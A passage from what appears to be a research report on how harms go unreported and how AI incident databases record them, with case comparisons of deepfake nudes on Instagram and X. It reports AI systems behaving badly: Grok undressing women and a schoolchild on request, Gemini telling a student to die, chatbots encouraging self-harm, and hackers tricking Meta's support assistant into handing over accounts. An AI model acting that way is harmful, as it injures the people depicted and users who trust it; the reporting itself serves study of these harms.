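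The interviews suggest two different reasons for silence. One man told nobody because he was ashamed that his pictures were public, and a woman still didn't know whether her friends had seen hers because she could not bring herself to ask. Another man said he would have gone straight to the police if he had known about the law that made sharing such images a crime in 2015. Publicizing the law might have been enough to get him to report, but it would have done little for the others.

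Not everyone who stays silent has suffered serious harm. Some of the people Mclocklin and colleagues interviewed described the experience as stressful but short-lived. In one of the US surveys they cite, men who had told nobody seemed more likely than women to say it "didn't bother" them, while women more often chose embarrassment. The survey's researchers did not test the difference. Counting every silent victim as equally harmed would therefore exaggerate the harm missing from the record.

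### Victims and complaints in the same year

The best recent estimate of how many Americans have sexual images of them distributed without their consent comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*, Leemis, Zhang Kudon and colleagues (2025) report answers from 15,609 adults. They estimate that this happened to 1.9 per cent of women, or about 2.4 million, in the previous 12 months, with a margin of error from roughly 1.9 to 2.9 million.

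The figure for men was almost as high, at 1.7 per cent or 2.1 million. This is surprising because Harlan and colleagues describe the abuse as "deeply gendered", and women in the CDC's survey were more likely to have experienced it in their lifetime (6.8 per cent against 4.2). The one-year figures don't measure severity, so women could still be suffering more serious cases. But men may be less visible than their share of victims would suggest. They make up about 47 per cent of the CDC's estimated victims in a year, but only eight of the 31 people in the UK interviews and two of the 11 who gave their gender in the US interviews.

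X and Reddit are the only companies among those that Harlan and colleagues examined that clearly publish separate counts of complaints about non-consensual images. Their figures do not match the CDC's estimate in any important respect:

| | CDC survey | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 4.5 million | 76,392 | 137,536 |
| What it counts | Adult victims | Reports | Reports |
| Where | United States | Worldwide | Worldwide |
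| When | The 12 months before interviews in September 2023 to September 2024 | July to December 2024 | January to June 2025 |
| Images sent only by text or email | Included | Excluded | Excluded |

There are about 21 American victims for every report to X or Reddit, which might suggest that about 5 per cent of victims report, but these figures are not enough to tell whether the true share is higher or lower. One victim can produce dozens of reports, as the participant with the helpful friends did, and many reports come from outside the United States, so reporting looks more common than it is. On the other hand, many victims' pictures never appeared on X or Reddit, and a victim who complained to Instagram instead is not counted as reporting, which makes reporting look less common than it is.

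The CDC's estimate has its own weaknesses. Only 16.5 per cent of the people the CDC approached responded, and the question also covers "revealing" pictures, which may include some that a platform would not remove. The CDC's *NISVS Frequently Asked Questions* adds that some victims won't say what happened to them when surveyed, perhaps because the abuser lives in the same house and might see the answers.

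### Reporting rates in crime, fraud and medicine

A survey can avoid the mismatch by asking the same people whether something happened to them and whether they reported it. The US government does this for crime. Victims reported almost half of violent crimes to the police in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025). They reported 73 per cent of robberies, 69 per cent of aggravated assaults and 40 per cent of simple assaults, but only 24 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults.

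People report the more serious of the two kinds of assault more often, but sexual assault does not follow this pattern at all. Ranking violent crimes by the number of police reports would badly underestimate sexual assault. Victims of sexual deepfakes may face much the same shame and disbelief as victims of sexual assault.

Fraud victims are much less likely to appear in a public record. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used three FTC surveys and found that about 45 per cent of victims complained to somebody other than family and friends, mostly to the seller or to a bank or card company. Only 4.8 per cent complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. If people harmed by a chatbot behave similarly, most who complain will write to the company that made it, and their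 complaints will stay private unless the company discloses them.

How often fraud victims complained depended heavily on the type of fraud. Sixty-one per cent complained when a company billed them for something they had never agreed to buy, but fewer than 20 per cent did when they paid for a fraudulent computer repair. A false charge appears on a bank statement, whereas someone who pays for a fake repair may believe it worked. Bad advice from an AI system is probably more like the fake repair, because the person who receives it may not realise it was bad.

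Surveys also leave out people who never realised they were victims. Raval, in *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, compared complaints with data on the victims in four law enforcement cases. In all four, there were several orders of magnitude fewer complaints than victims, a far lower complaint rate than Anderson found. Part of the gap may come from customers who never noticed the fraud. Areas with more victims did have more complaints, so complaints still gave some indication of where the harm was.

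Drug safety researchers have looked for the harm themselves. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared side effects found through intensive monitoring with those in official reporting systems. In the median study, 94 per cent of the side effects were missing from the official system. In some studies of general practice, the median share missing was 95 per cent for all side effects but 80 per cent for serious ones, so the serious ones were about four times as likely to be reported. In hospital studies, the median was 95 per cent even for serious side effects.

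Reporting rates can vary widely even for severe drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which only 4 per cent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian hospital, staff had filed reports for 71.6 per cent of patients with severe skin reactions. According to *Reporting of drug induced depression and fatal and non-fatal suicidal behaviour*, safety warnings and bad press about a drug also affect how many reports the UK's system receives.

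For a long time, only health professionals could report side effects in many countries, so these failures are not mainly the patients' fault. Doctors miss most cases even though they have training and a reporting system designed for them. A member of the public who thinks an AI system has caused harm usually has neither.

### Who reports less

Education has the most consistent effect on whether people report harm. Anderson found that better-educated fraud victims were more likely to complain. In medicine, *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies, and all three that linked reporting to education found the same pattern. Individual studies also linked reporting to higher income in South Korea, higher social grade in the United Kingdom and living in a city in Ghana, although some of these results concern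 people's intentions rather than their actions. The most common obstacle, found in ten of the 13 studies, was that some patients had not recognised a side effect or did not know that they could or should report it.

The evidence on age is mixed. Age made no significant difference among the fraud victims Anderson studied. Older patients were more likely to report side effects in two of the studies that Costa and colleagues reviewed and less likely in a third. The evidence on children is clearer, at least for crime. According to Crime in America's *USDOJ-States With The Highest Rates For Violent And Property Crimes-2024*, which cites federal data, 74 per cent of violence against juveniles was not reported to the police.

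The results on race partly contradict the expectation that disadvantaged groups report less. Latino fraud victims complained less often than others, but the overall differences between racial and ethnic groups in Anderson's data were not statistically significant. For violent crime, Law Officer's *Department of Justice Data on Violent Crime and Race*, which quotes figures from another year of the national crime survey, gives a lower reporting rate for white victims (37 per cent) than for Black and Hispanic victims (49 per cent each).

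These raw percentages do not adjust for the kind of crime, so Black and Hispanic victims may have reported more because they suffered more serious violence. They may also have been more willing to report the same crime. Either way, correcting a database by assuming that minority victims always report less would be a mistake. Willingness to call the police about an assault is also weak evidence that someone would complain to a bank about its lending model.

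These differences matter for the method described earlier of testing complaints for group harm. One example assumed that no group's reporting rate was more than 25 per cent above the average. In the same crime figures, the average reporting rate was 41 per cent, and the rate for Black and Hispanic victims was about 20 per cent above that, just inside the limit. Rates differ much more between kinds of harm, since victims report robbery three times as often as sexual assault. Counting complaints is therefore probably riskier for comparing kinds of AI harm than for comparing two groups who suffered the same kind.

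None of these findings address language barriers. Qiwei and colleagues conducted all their interviews in English, which excluded victims who could not have completed a reporting form in English.

### Asking people about harm from AI

There is much less evidence from people harmed by AI systems. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts, some from users and others from people who knew them. People giving second-hand accounts were asked whether the user had believed the AI was conscious, alive or a real person. Someone with that belief is unlikely to complain about the chatbot, so accepting reports from relatives and friends can capture cases that a form for users alone would miss.

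Incident databases hold far fewer individual cases of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues searched incident records for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. After removing duplicates and articles about chatbots' general behaviour, they had one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. The comparison is loose because the 185 accounts also cover other kinds of harm. The accounts come from volunteers, so they can't show what share of affected users ever told anyone.

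Children depend almost entirely on other people to report for them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and AI from three public databases. None contained a child's own account, and every case came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that somebody could report, according to the paper.

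No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a representative sample of people both whether an AI system had harmed them and whether they had told anyone. The national crime survey would be a good template, and even a rough answer would be better than borrowing a reporting rate from fraud or medicine. But such a survey would miss a loan applicant who doesn't know that a model scored her lower because of her college. To find her, researchers would need to search the lender's files instead of waiting for her to complain, an approach closer to that of the drug safety studies.

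## What AI incident databases contain and leave out

Nobody appears to have drawn a random sample of people harmed by AI and checked how many are in an incident database. The next best evidence is the contents of the databases, which can show whether and how low-visibility harms get recorded, but not how many people are missing.

### How cases get in

According to Mengesha and colleagues, AIID held 1,460 incidents by about spring 2026 and had received 5,866 submissions, most of them news articles. AIID's correspondence with its contributors suggests that most of them submit articles they happen to read about AI failures, though some set up keyword alerts or run searches.

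AIM draws on news articles and has no contributors. Event Registry, a commercial news service, groups articles about the same event into clusters, and language models label each cluster an incident, a hazard or neither. The OECD describes the sources as "reputable international news outlets", so a case that only a small local paper covered may never reach the language models. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, AIM had 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many as AIID, and 5,312 hazards. However, because of AIM's four-day window, a lawsuit filed months after an injury can become a second entry.

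A third catalogue, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), works much like AIID. Members of the public submit published reports, mostly from news and trade media, and editors review them.

The databases are growing quickly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new AIID incident numbers from May to July 2026, up from 108 between November and January. The OECD's monitor, AIM, listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in September 2026. This growth is weak evidence that AI is doing more harm, because AIID's editors also add old cases and AIM's intake grows with the amount of AI news. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

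*Whose Risks Count?* pooled the three databases in September 2026 and used language models to remove duplicates and AIM entries that involved no actual harm. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016. AIID and AIAAIC together held 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 were only in AIM. AIID's numbering had reached only 1,697 that month, so AIAAIC must have supplied at least 1,175 incidents that AIID lacked.

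Each catalogue therefore lacks many cases that a similar one includes, even though all three rely on published reports. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller than these figures. The models kept records separate when a match was uncertain, so some of AIM's 6,129 may be duplicates, and AIAAIC covers "controversies" that AIID's editors might reject.

### Who submits the reports

A few frequent reporters send most of the reports of AI harm in the AI Incident Database (AIID), as copyright records suggested they would. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84 per cent, an average of 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the rest.

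*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of March 2025. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors had submitted one. The top submitters were current or former AIID editors. AIID also describes a leader of its board as a leading contributor of reports.

The number of contributors has grown much more slowly than the database. Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 named submitters in 2024, when AIID held just over 750 incidents. By 2026 the incident count had nearly doubled, but the number of named contributors had risen by only 28 per cent.

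As predicted, a few people submit many of the reports in AIID, but the prediction was wrong about who they would be. Frequent copyright complainants are companies with a financial interest in each complaint, whereas AIID's frequent reporters are mostly the people who run the archive, and they gain nothing from a false entry. However, the interests and free time of these few people help determine what the public record contains. For example, Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. They suspect that the number of police cases partly reflects the choices of a small team of editors, who submitted many of the reports.

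One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped collecting articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when time ran out. The number of reports attached to an incident, such as AIID's 34 on Grok's antisemitic posts, therefore partly reflects an editor's persistence and is a poor measure of press attention.

### Whose harm the entries describe

Richards and colleagues sorted AIID's incidents by who was harmed, and an incident could belong to more than one group. Thirty-nine per cent of incidents harmed the public, meaning people going about ordinary civic life, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. Thirty-five per cent harmed users of the AI system, and 34 per cent harmed vulnerable people, such as children, elderly people and members of minorities.

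So AIID does not ignore vulnerable people, but the label is broad. It covers a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex that produced racist replies, whether or not anyone could identify a person they harmed. The 34 per cent also has no baseline. AIID badly underrepresents vulnerable people if they suffer 60 per cent of AI harm, but overrepresents them if they suffer 20 per cent.

The same difficulty affects the finding that large technology companies built or ran the AI system in 35 per cent of incidents. Their products have so many users that this figure could be too high or too low.

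In 9.4 per cent of AIID's incidents, nobody knew who had developed or used the system. About 80 per cent of these cases involved deepfakes. In the pooled data, *Whose Risks Count?* found no named organisation behind 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of malicious use. Evidently a harm can be recorded without an identified culprit if people can tell that AI was involved. Parents who find a fake nude of their daughter, for example, can report it without knowing which app produced it. A rejected loan applicant, however, knows who refused her but not that a model was involved.

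#### The mix of harms

The AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* reports that, early in the database's history, only 24 per cent of its incidents concerned physical health and safety, while more than half concerned harms to social and political systems, psychology and civil liberties. Most incidents affected some demographic groups more than others, and of those, 30 per cent involved differences by race and 19 per cent differences by sex. A database built on news stories can therefore include many cases of discrimination.

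Many of the more recent entries involve deception. Malicious use made up 43 per cent of the 9,001 pooled incidents. TechRound, a technology news site, reports that the publication Cybernews counted 346 AIID cases for 2025 and classed 179 of them, just over half, as deepfakes. These counts use different categories, so they can't establish a precise trend. Deepfakes have become easier to make, but they also give journalists an obvious story with a picture, and the counts don't show how much each of these explains the large share of deepfakes.

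The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted AIM's reports into 14 themes and found that some themes' share of coverage was rising and others' was falling. A theme's share can fall even if the harm has not decreased, because another theme has become more newsworthy.

#### Harms to children

The most detailed study of a single group of victims is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Its 1,331 child-related incidents comprise 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. Two researchers read each one and chose the main harm to an individual child. About two-thirds of the incidents fell into two broad categories, harm to a child's dignity or identity and psychological harm. The leading specific harms within those two categories were:

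| Harm to the child | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Sexualisation | 316 |
| Sexual exploitation | 131 |
| Addiction or compulsive use | 79 |
| Self-harm | 69 |
| Deterioration in health | 66 |

Sexualisation appears four times as often as compulsive use, but it probably doesn't affect more children, since many children use AI products and few become the subject of a fake nude. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns against using these counts to rank how many children each problem affects. The sexual cases may still deserve most of the attention if they are much more serious.

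No incident had desensitisation or stigmatisation as its main individual harm. The coding method partly explains this, because each incident could have only one main individual harm, so any lesser one would go unrecorded. The coders also agreed only moderately well on the broad categories of harm, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

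### Languages and countries

Most studies of these databases describe them as biased and largely agree on the direction. Mengesha and colleagues write that the databases favour acute, dramatic events reported in English. Richards and colleagues describe AIID's sources as almost exclusively English. These are informed judgements, some from people who have run AIID for years, but none of the studies tested them against an independent count of harms.

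Researchers do not appear to have published a full breakdown of entries by country or language either. AIM sorts its entries by country, so a breakdown by country would be easy to produce, but identifying underreporting would also require an estimate of how much harm occurred in each country.

The OECD's descriptions of AIM's intake are inconsistent. Its *Event Registry data* puts the intake at more than 150,000 English articles a day. The OECD's methodology page gives the same figure without mentioning English, and an OECD article about the monitor's launch describes more than a million stories a day from 150,000 sources. If the first description is right, AIM may draw mainly on English articles. It does include some in other languages. *Whose Risks Count?* found that the articles in an AIM entry about Meta's collection of data on teenagers were in Greek.

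Some AIID contributors also use language models and Google Translate to cover non-English sources, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The database includes reports about fake nudes of schoolgirls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo and about scammers who convinced a Frenchwoman that she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt. Both stories received coverage well beyond their own countries, so they provide little evidence of how well AIID captures cases that only the local press covered.

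Researchers could settle much of this by searching a year of newspapers in Indonesian or Portuguese for harm involving AI and checking how many of the cases AIID and AIM contain. This would measure how many reported cases the databases miss because of translation and editing, but it would not capture harms that no newspaper covered.

### Company filings as an alternative record

Companies that build and use AI know about harms that journalists never hear of, so their disclosures might fill some of the gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* tested one kind of disclosure, the filings in which companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must report risks that could matter to investors. The study used a language model to sort AI incidents and passages from these filings into 24 types of risk, then checked whether a company had mentioned the relevant type before an incident or in its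 next filing.

Of the 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after the incident, 950 involved a type of risk that the company mentioned at neither time. Companies did not mention the relevant risk for 33 per cent of system failures, such as crashes and false information, but for 98 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and concentration of power.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about "harmful content". The same month, changes to Google's search system reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, but Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings.

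All 1,901 incidents were already in a database, so the study can't measure what the databases miss. It does show that they contain diffuse harms that companies leave out of their filings. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents. This doesn't mean they broke the law, since they need to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. The study used a lenient test, under which even a vague sentence about flawed algorithms could count as a mention.

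AIID has had little more success getting companies to contribute. Its editors label some reports as responses, which are supposed to be public statements from whoever built or used the system. Richards and colleagues read all 163 reports with that label and found only five that qualified. Many of the others recorded what victims, parents or legislators had said. The "Responded" tag on AIID's Grok entry is therefore not, by itself, reliable evidence of an official reply.

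#### Delays between harm and record

*Whose Risks Count?* also measures delay from the start of a harm rather than from a complaint, which is rare. Where both dates were known, the median gap between the start of the harm and the date under which a database listed it was 117 days. For the middle half of cases, the gap ranged from 5 to 485 days.

The figure is rough. The typical delay may be longer, because fewer than half of the 9,001 incidents had a known starting date, and those without one probably include many of the slowest harms. But when only the starting year was known, the study used 1 January, which lengthens some gaps. The listed date also doesn't show when anyone acted on the harm. For AIM, it is the date of a news story, and the victim may have received help long before then or not at all.

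### One entry can stand for one person or thousands

Counting AIID entries gives equal weight to cases of very different scale. One entry covers Rebecca Green, the Australian patient whose medical record reportedly contained a false claim of drug use. Another covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped the authorities wrongly accuse families of fraud. Many of those families' children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned.

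Paeth and colleagues discuss whether to record the Dutch scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. They note that it has no clear end and no clear beginning, because nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. Separate entries would require details about each family that a public archive doesn't have and perhaps should not publish.

An estimate of how much a database misses can depend on whether it counts incidents or victims. Suppose a database contains 90 incidents with one victim each and ten with 1,000 victims each, and has missed one more incident with 1,000 victims. It has missed about 1 per cent of incidents but 9 per cent of victims. If the missing incident had only one victim, the database would still have missed about 1 per cent of incidents, but only about 0.01 per cent of victims.

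AIID's editors have proposed recording a "variant", instead of writing a full new entry, when the same system causes a similar harm for the same reasons. If a translation tool produced similar insults for thousands of users, the database could list one incident with many variants. Someone would still have to submit each variant, so the editors could record repeated harms with less work but would still miss the people who never reported.

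Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harms each AIID entry represented. For chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they estimated that 12 entries from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. In AIM, by contrast, the 77 matching entries described only three individual cases.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify 1,600 AIID incidents by risk, cause and harm. According to the initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model rates the severity of each incident on 13 types of harm, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". Because it rates incidents one at a time, it "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events", such as worker displacement. The "Negligible" rating also covers incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so an incident in which a customer was overcharged by three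 dollars could get the same rating as one in which the customer lost nothing.

Whether a Dutch family counts as missing from the record depends on what the record is for. One entry is enough to warn another government against a similar algorithm, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know how many families suffered, which suffered most, or whether any are still waiting for help.

### False and doubtful entries

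One incident in AIM, the X audit, had no real victims. Researchers reported AI-generated nudes of five women who don't exist. The OECD's *X (Twitter) Fails to Remove AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes Reported as Nonconsensual Content* labels the study an "AI incident" and lists psychological and reputational harm. Its AI-generated explanation refers to "ongoing harm to individuals' rights".

The language models gave conflicting labels to articles about the X audit. They labelled the articles from The Verge and 404 Media "complementary information", AIM's term for useful background, and the explanation for 404 Media's article correctly described the event as a research study. They labelled the other two articles as incidents, but these were Mashable's story and its Southeast Asian edition, under the same headline. AIM had therefore counted one story twice, and it was the only story labelled as an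 incident.

The audit revealed a weakness that could harm real women, so labeling it a "hazard" would have been defensible. Instead, press coverage of the audit led to an incident with no victim being added to the record. A woman whose own report X ignored would not appear there unless the press covered her too.

Other AIM entries have similar problems. In September 2026 the newest item in its listing was a study in which AI agents in a simulated environment developed their own shorthand. Mengesha and colleagues found that AIM also includes articles that describe a general pattern or a possible vulnerability rather than an event. *Whose Risks Count?* screened AIM's reports for actual harm before using them, and anyone who counts AIM's incidents should probably do the same.

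AIID has human editors, but its entries are allegations, and some remain unproved. One unproved entry concerns fake nudes of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Richards and colleagues write that students and staff reportedly saw the pictures in private chats, but that the police had not recovered any. Deleting every unproved entry would make the remaining entries more certain, but it would also remove victims whose evidence had disappeared.

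AIID's labels can mislead even when the event is real. After hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts, AIID listed the hackers as deployers of the system alongside Meta. *Whose Risks Count?* therefore ignored the database's labels and worked out from the articles who was responsible.

The evidence here only partly supports the prediction that easy, unchecked reporting would attract many false reports. The content studies describe duplicated, mislabelled and poorly evidenced entries rather than deliberate hoaxes, which fits the idea that people lie less when a report can't get anything taken down. But nobody seems to have checked a random sample of AIID or AIM entries against outside evidence, as researchers did with takedown requests, so the error rates of both databases are unknown.

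### How quiet harms get in

Some harms enter the databases even though no victim could have noticed them. Stanford researchers tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of recorded interviews. The systems got about 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. A Black customer whose phone misheard her could not have known that it misheard white customers much less often. *Whose Risks Count?* nevertheless includes the study among its pooled incidents. Most of the companies' filings at the time named no AI harm.

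Researchers at a hospital found that a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors than its maker had advertised. Their finding became an AIID incident. Other incidents entered the database through lawsuits, including allegations that the insurer UnitedHealth used a flawed AI system to deny medical coverage. Mengesha and colleagues rank both academic findings and litigation in the middle for likelihood of inclusion.

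AIID also includes more harm by governments than one might expect from a record that depends on publicity. Figures from Richards and colleagues imply that in about a tenth of its incidents, a public body used another organisation's AI system and harmed the public. About a third of these involved the police, and some ended in wrongful arrests.

In the speech, sepsis and insurance cases, someone had the access or legal power to look for the harm. The Stanford researchers could run recordings through commercial speech tools, and the hospital researchers could compare the sepsis tool's warnings with what happened to patients. Outsiders can't easily test a lender's model, which may be why the Earnest case needed an attorney general.

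AIID now classifies a statistical disparity alone as an issue rather than an incident, which may narrow this route. An editor who received the speech recognition study today might classify it as an issue because it is a laboratory comparison, even though the difference it measured affected people every time they spoke to their phones.

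## Similar harms with different publicity

An incident database can't show whether a neglected victim would have fared better with more attention. Comparing similar harms that received different amounts of attention gives better evidence, especially when a company explains why it treated them differently. A single case in which the company cites publicity is enough to show that publicity sometimes decides the outcome, but these comparisons can't show how often, because they only include cases that someone noticed and so leave out the most obscure victims.

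The table gives the earliest known dates for five cases. A response counts as effective if it removed the material or at least partly stopped the practice.

| Case | Harm began | First known complaint | First known press coverage | First effective response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes of Taylor Swift on X | 24 January 2024 | Within hours, from fans | Within two days | Removal after about 17 hours |
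| Grok undressing women on X, first wave | By 4 May 2025 | May 2025 | 6 May 2025 | Grok refused requests about pictures posted after 7 May |
| Sexualised video of a private woman on Instagram | September 2025 | A few days later | None known | Decision by Meta's Oversight Board in 2026 |
| Grok undressing women on X, second wave | About 20 December 2025 | Not known | By 2 January 2026 | Restrictions on 8–9 and 14 January |
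| False fraud accusations by a Michigan computer system | October 2013 | 2015 lawsuit, or earlier | By 2016 | Automatic accusations ended in 2015 |

### Two public figures and a private woman

The Oversight Board is a semi-independent body that reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. In April 2024, it took up two AI-generated nude images, one resembling a public figure from India and the other a public figure from the United States, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Must Do More to Stop AI-Generated Explicit Images* (2024). The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), published that July, doesn't name the women or give the dates the images appeared.

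A user reported the Indian image on Instagram as pornography. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so software closed it. The user appealed, and the software closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board chose the case and the company decided that leaving it up had been an error.

The American image appeared in a Facebook group for AI art. Meta's specialists had already removed an identical image and added it to a bank of known images. Software removes new posts that match an image in the bank, so the second copy was removed automatically.

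Meta added the Indian image to the bank only after the Board asked why it had not done so. The company replied that it had relied on media reports as a sign that the American image was spreading, and that there were no such reports about the Indian one.

This is unusually direct evidence, because Meta itself gave media coverage as its reason for banking the American image, so the reason doesn't have to be inferred from the timing. Meta also accepted that both images broke its rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop". The harms weren't identical, since the American image showed someone groping the woman and therefore broke a second rule, but Meta didn't cite that as its reason for banking the image. Meta's explanation covers only the bank, and the Oversight Board doesn't say how the first American copy reached Meta's specialists, so media coverage may or may not have mattered at that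 stage.

Meta had a sensible reason to be careful about which images it banked, because if staff bank a lawful picture by mistake, the software will remove every copy of it. A newspaper report that an image is fake and spreading is easy to obtain and helps show that banking it is justified. The Board objected that many victims have no public profile, so they must either put up with the images or find and report every copy themselves. Both women in the 2024 decision were public figures, and a private victim could expect even less coverage than the Indian woman received.

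Experienced helpers also had trouble with Meta's rules. The RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims get AI-generated sexual images removed, told the Board that it had never heard of the rule both images broke. It had been reporting such images under other headings.

The Board returned to the problem in 2026 in a case about a woman who was not a public figure. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video in September 2025 that showed her adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear briefly visible. The next day, Meta's software flagged the video as potentially harmful but did not prioritise it for human review. The software looks especially for posts that are likely to go viral, so a post's expected reach affects its place in the queue before anyone complains. A video can ruin a woman's reputation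 even if only her family and neighbours see it, although prioritising by reach makes sense if harm grows with the size of the audience.

Two users reported the video a few days later, and one appealed, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board asked. Meta's specialists then decided to leave it up for adults. The company explained that they had no sign the woman was "a real person" because she had not reported the video herself. If she had, Meta would have counted it as non-consensual intimate imagery. She had already closed her account, and the person who appealed was a friend.

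Meta said it can't tell whether a stranger who claims to speak for someone in a video really does, and that accepting such claims would lead it to remove videos of consenting adults. It does accept evidence from police, the media and approved organisations, and it told the Oversight Board that the same signals apply to public and private figures. But a famous woman is much more likely to have a newspaper article to cite, and the Board concluded that public figures have "more meaningful reporting pathways". The Board ordered the video's removal and recommended that users be able to name trusted friends or relatives to report on their behalf.

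### Taylor Swift and less famous people on X

On 24 January 2024, an X user posted AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. One post drew more than 45 million views and stayed up for around 17 hours, according to a Verge report quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. The Jamaica Observer's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024) gives 47 million views for one image. By that Friday, the White House press secretary had called the images "alarming".

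Press coverage may have come too late to cause the removal. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reports that the images drew 27 million views in 19 hours and that X had already suspended the account. Some of Swift's fans said they had brought about the suspension by reporting the images in large numbers. If so, attention from users was enough to get the account suspended, but few victims have millions of fans who could do the same for them.

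In the audit of X from the same year, the platform left up every little-seen picture that the researchers reported as non-consensual nudity. The Swift episode suggests that fame might have helped get pictures removed. But the 17 hours that removal took in her case was not especially fast, since X took only slightly longer on average to remove equally little-seen pictures reported for copyright.

A less famous X user had her followers try the same tactic as Swift's fans. DUBAWA, a Nigerian fact-checking organisation, interviewed a woman known as Minah in 2025 after another user got Grok to replace her clothes with a bra in a photograph. She reported the post, and X replied that it did not break the rules. Her followers reported the account that made the request. X suspended the account but restored it within minutes, and the post was still up when DUBAWA checked. X may have treated her differently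 from Swift because the picture was less explicit, not because she was less well known.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, found a schoolchild among the people whose pictures Grok altered in the winter of 2025–26. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, a user had turned her "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. The group's sample ended on 8 January and the post was still live on 15 January, so it had been up for at least a week. Nobody has established whether anyone reported it. Of the sexualised images of children in the sample, 29 per cent were still accessible that day, though X may not have removed all the others itself.

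Fame doesn't reliably get an image removed. Ashley St. Clair, a well-known commentator and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexual images that Grok had made of her. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she said she had asked publicly and privately for their removal, without success. Her relationship with Musk makes her case an unusual test of how xAI treats prominent people. But that June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem extended to other famous women.

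### A quick response for obscure victims

In the spring of 2025, anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to "remove her clothes". Grok would not make her fully nude but would post a picture of her in underwear or a bikini beneath the original. In DUBAWA's earliest dated example, a woman posted a holiday picture on 3 May and Grok undressed her the next day. According to Newcombe's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, the practice seems to have first become popular in Kenya.

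A Kenyan news site reported the practice on 6 May in *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot* (Gachie, 2025). The technology site 404 Media covered it the same day in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025), after a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat pointed it out. Grok then began refusing such requests about pictures posted after 7 May, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

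Hardly anyone had heard of these women, but a researcher and two reporters drew attention to what was happening to them, and the product changed within about a day of the first known news coverage. The case shows that obscure victims don't always have to wait for a response, but it is consistent with publicity being important.

The change also helped future victims more than existing ones. X left Minah's picture up, and another altered picture had 121,700 views by 24 May. DUBAWA described the requests as "becoming a norm", which suggests that Grok may not have refused all of them.

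### Grok's second wave

Grok's image editing became a much larger problem that winter. According to Harrison Dupré's timeline in *Live Coverage*, Musk announced a feature on 24 December 2025 that let X users alter other people's pictures without asking them. On 31 December he posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in the *New York Times*.

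#### How many images

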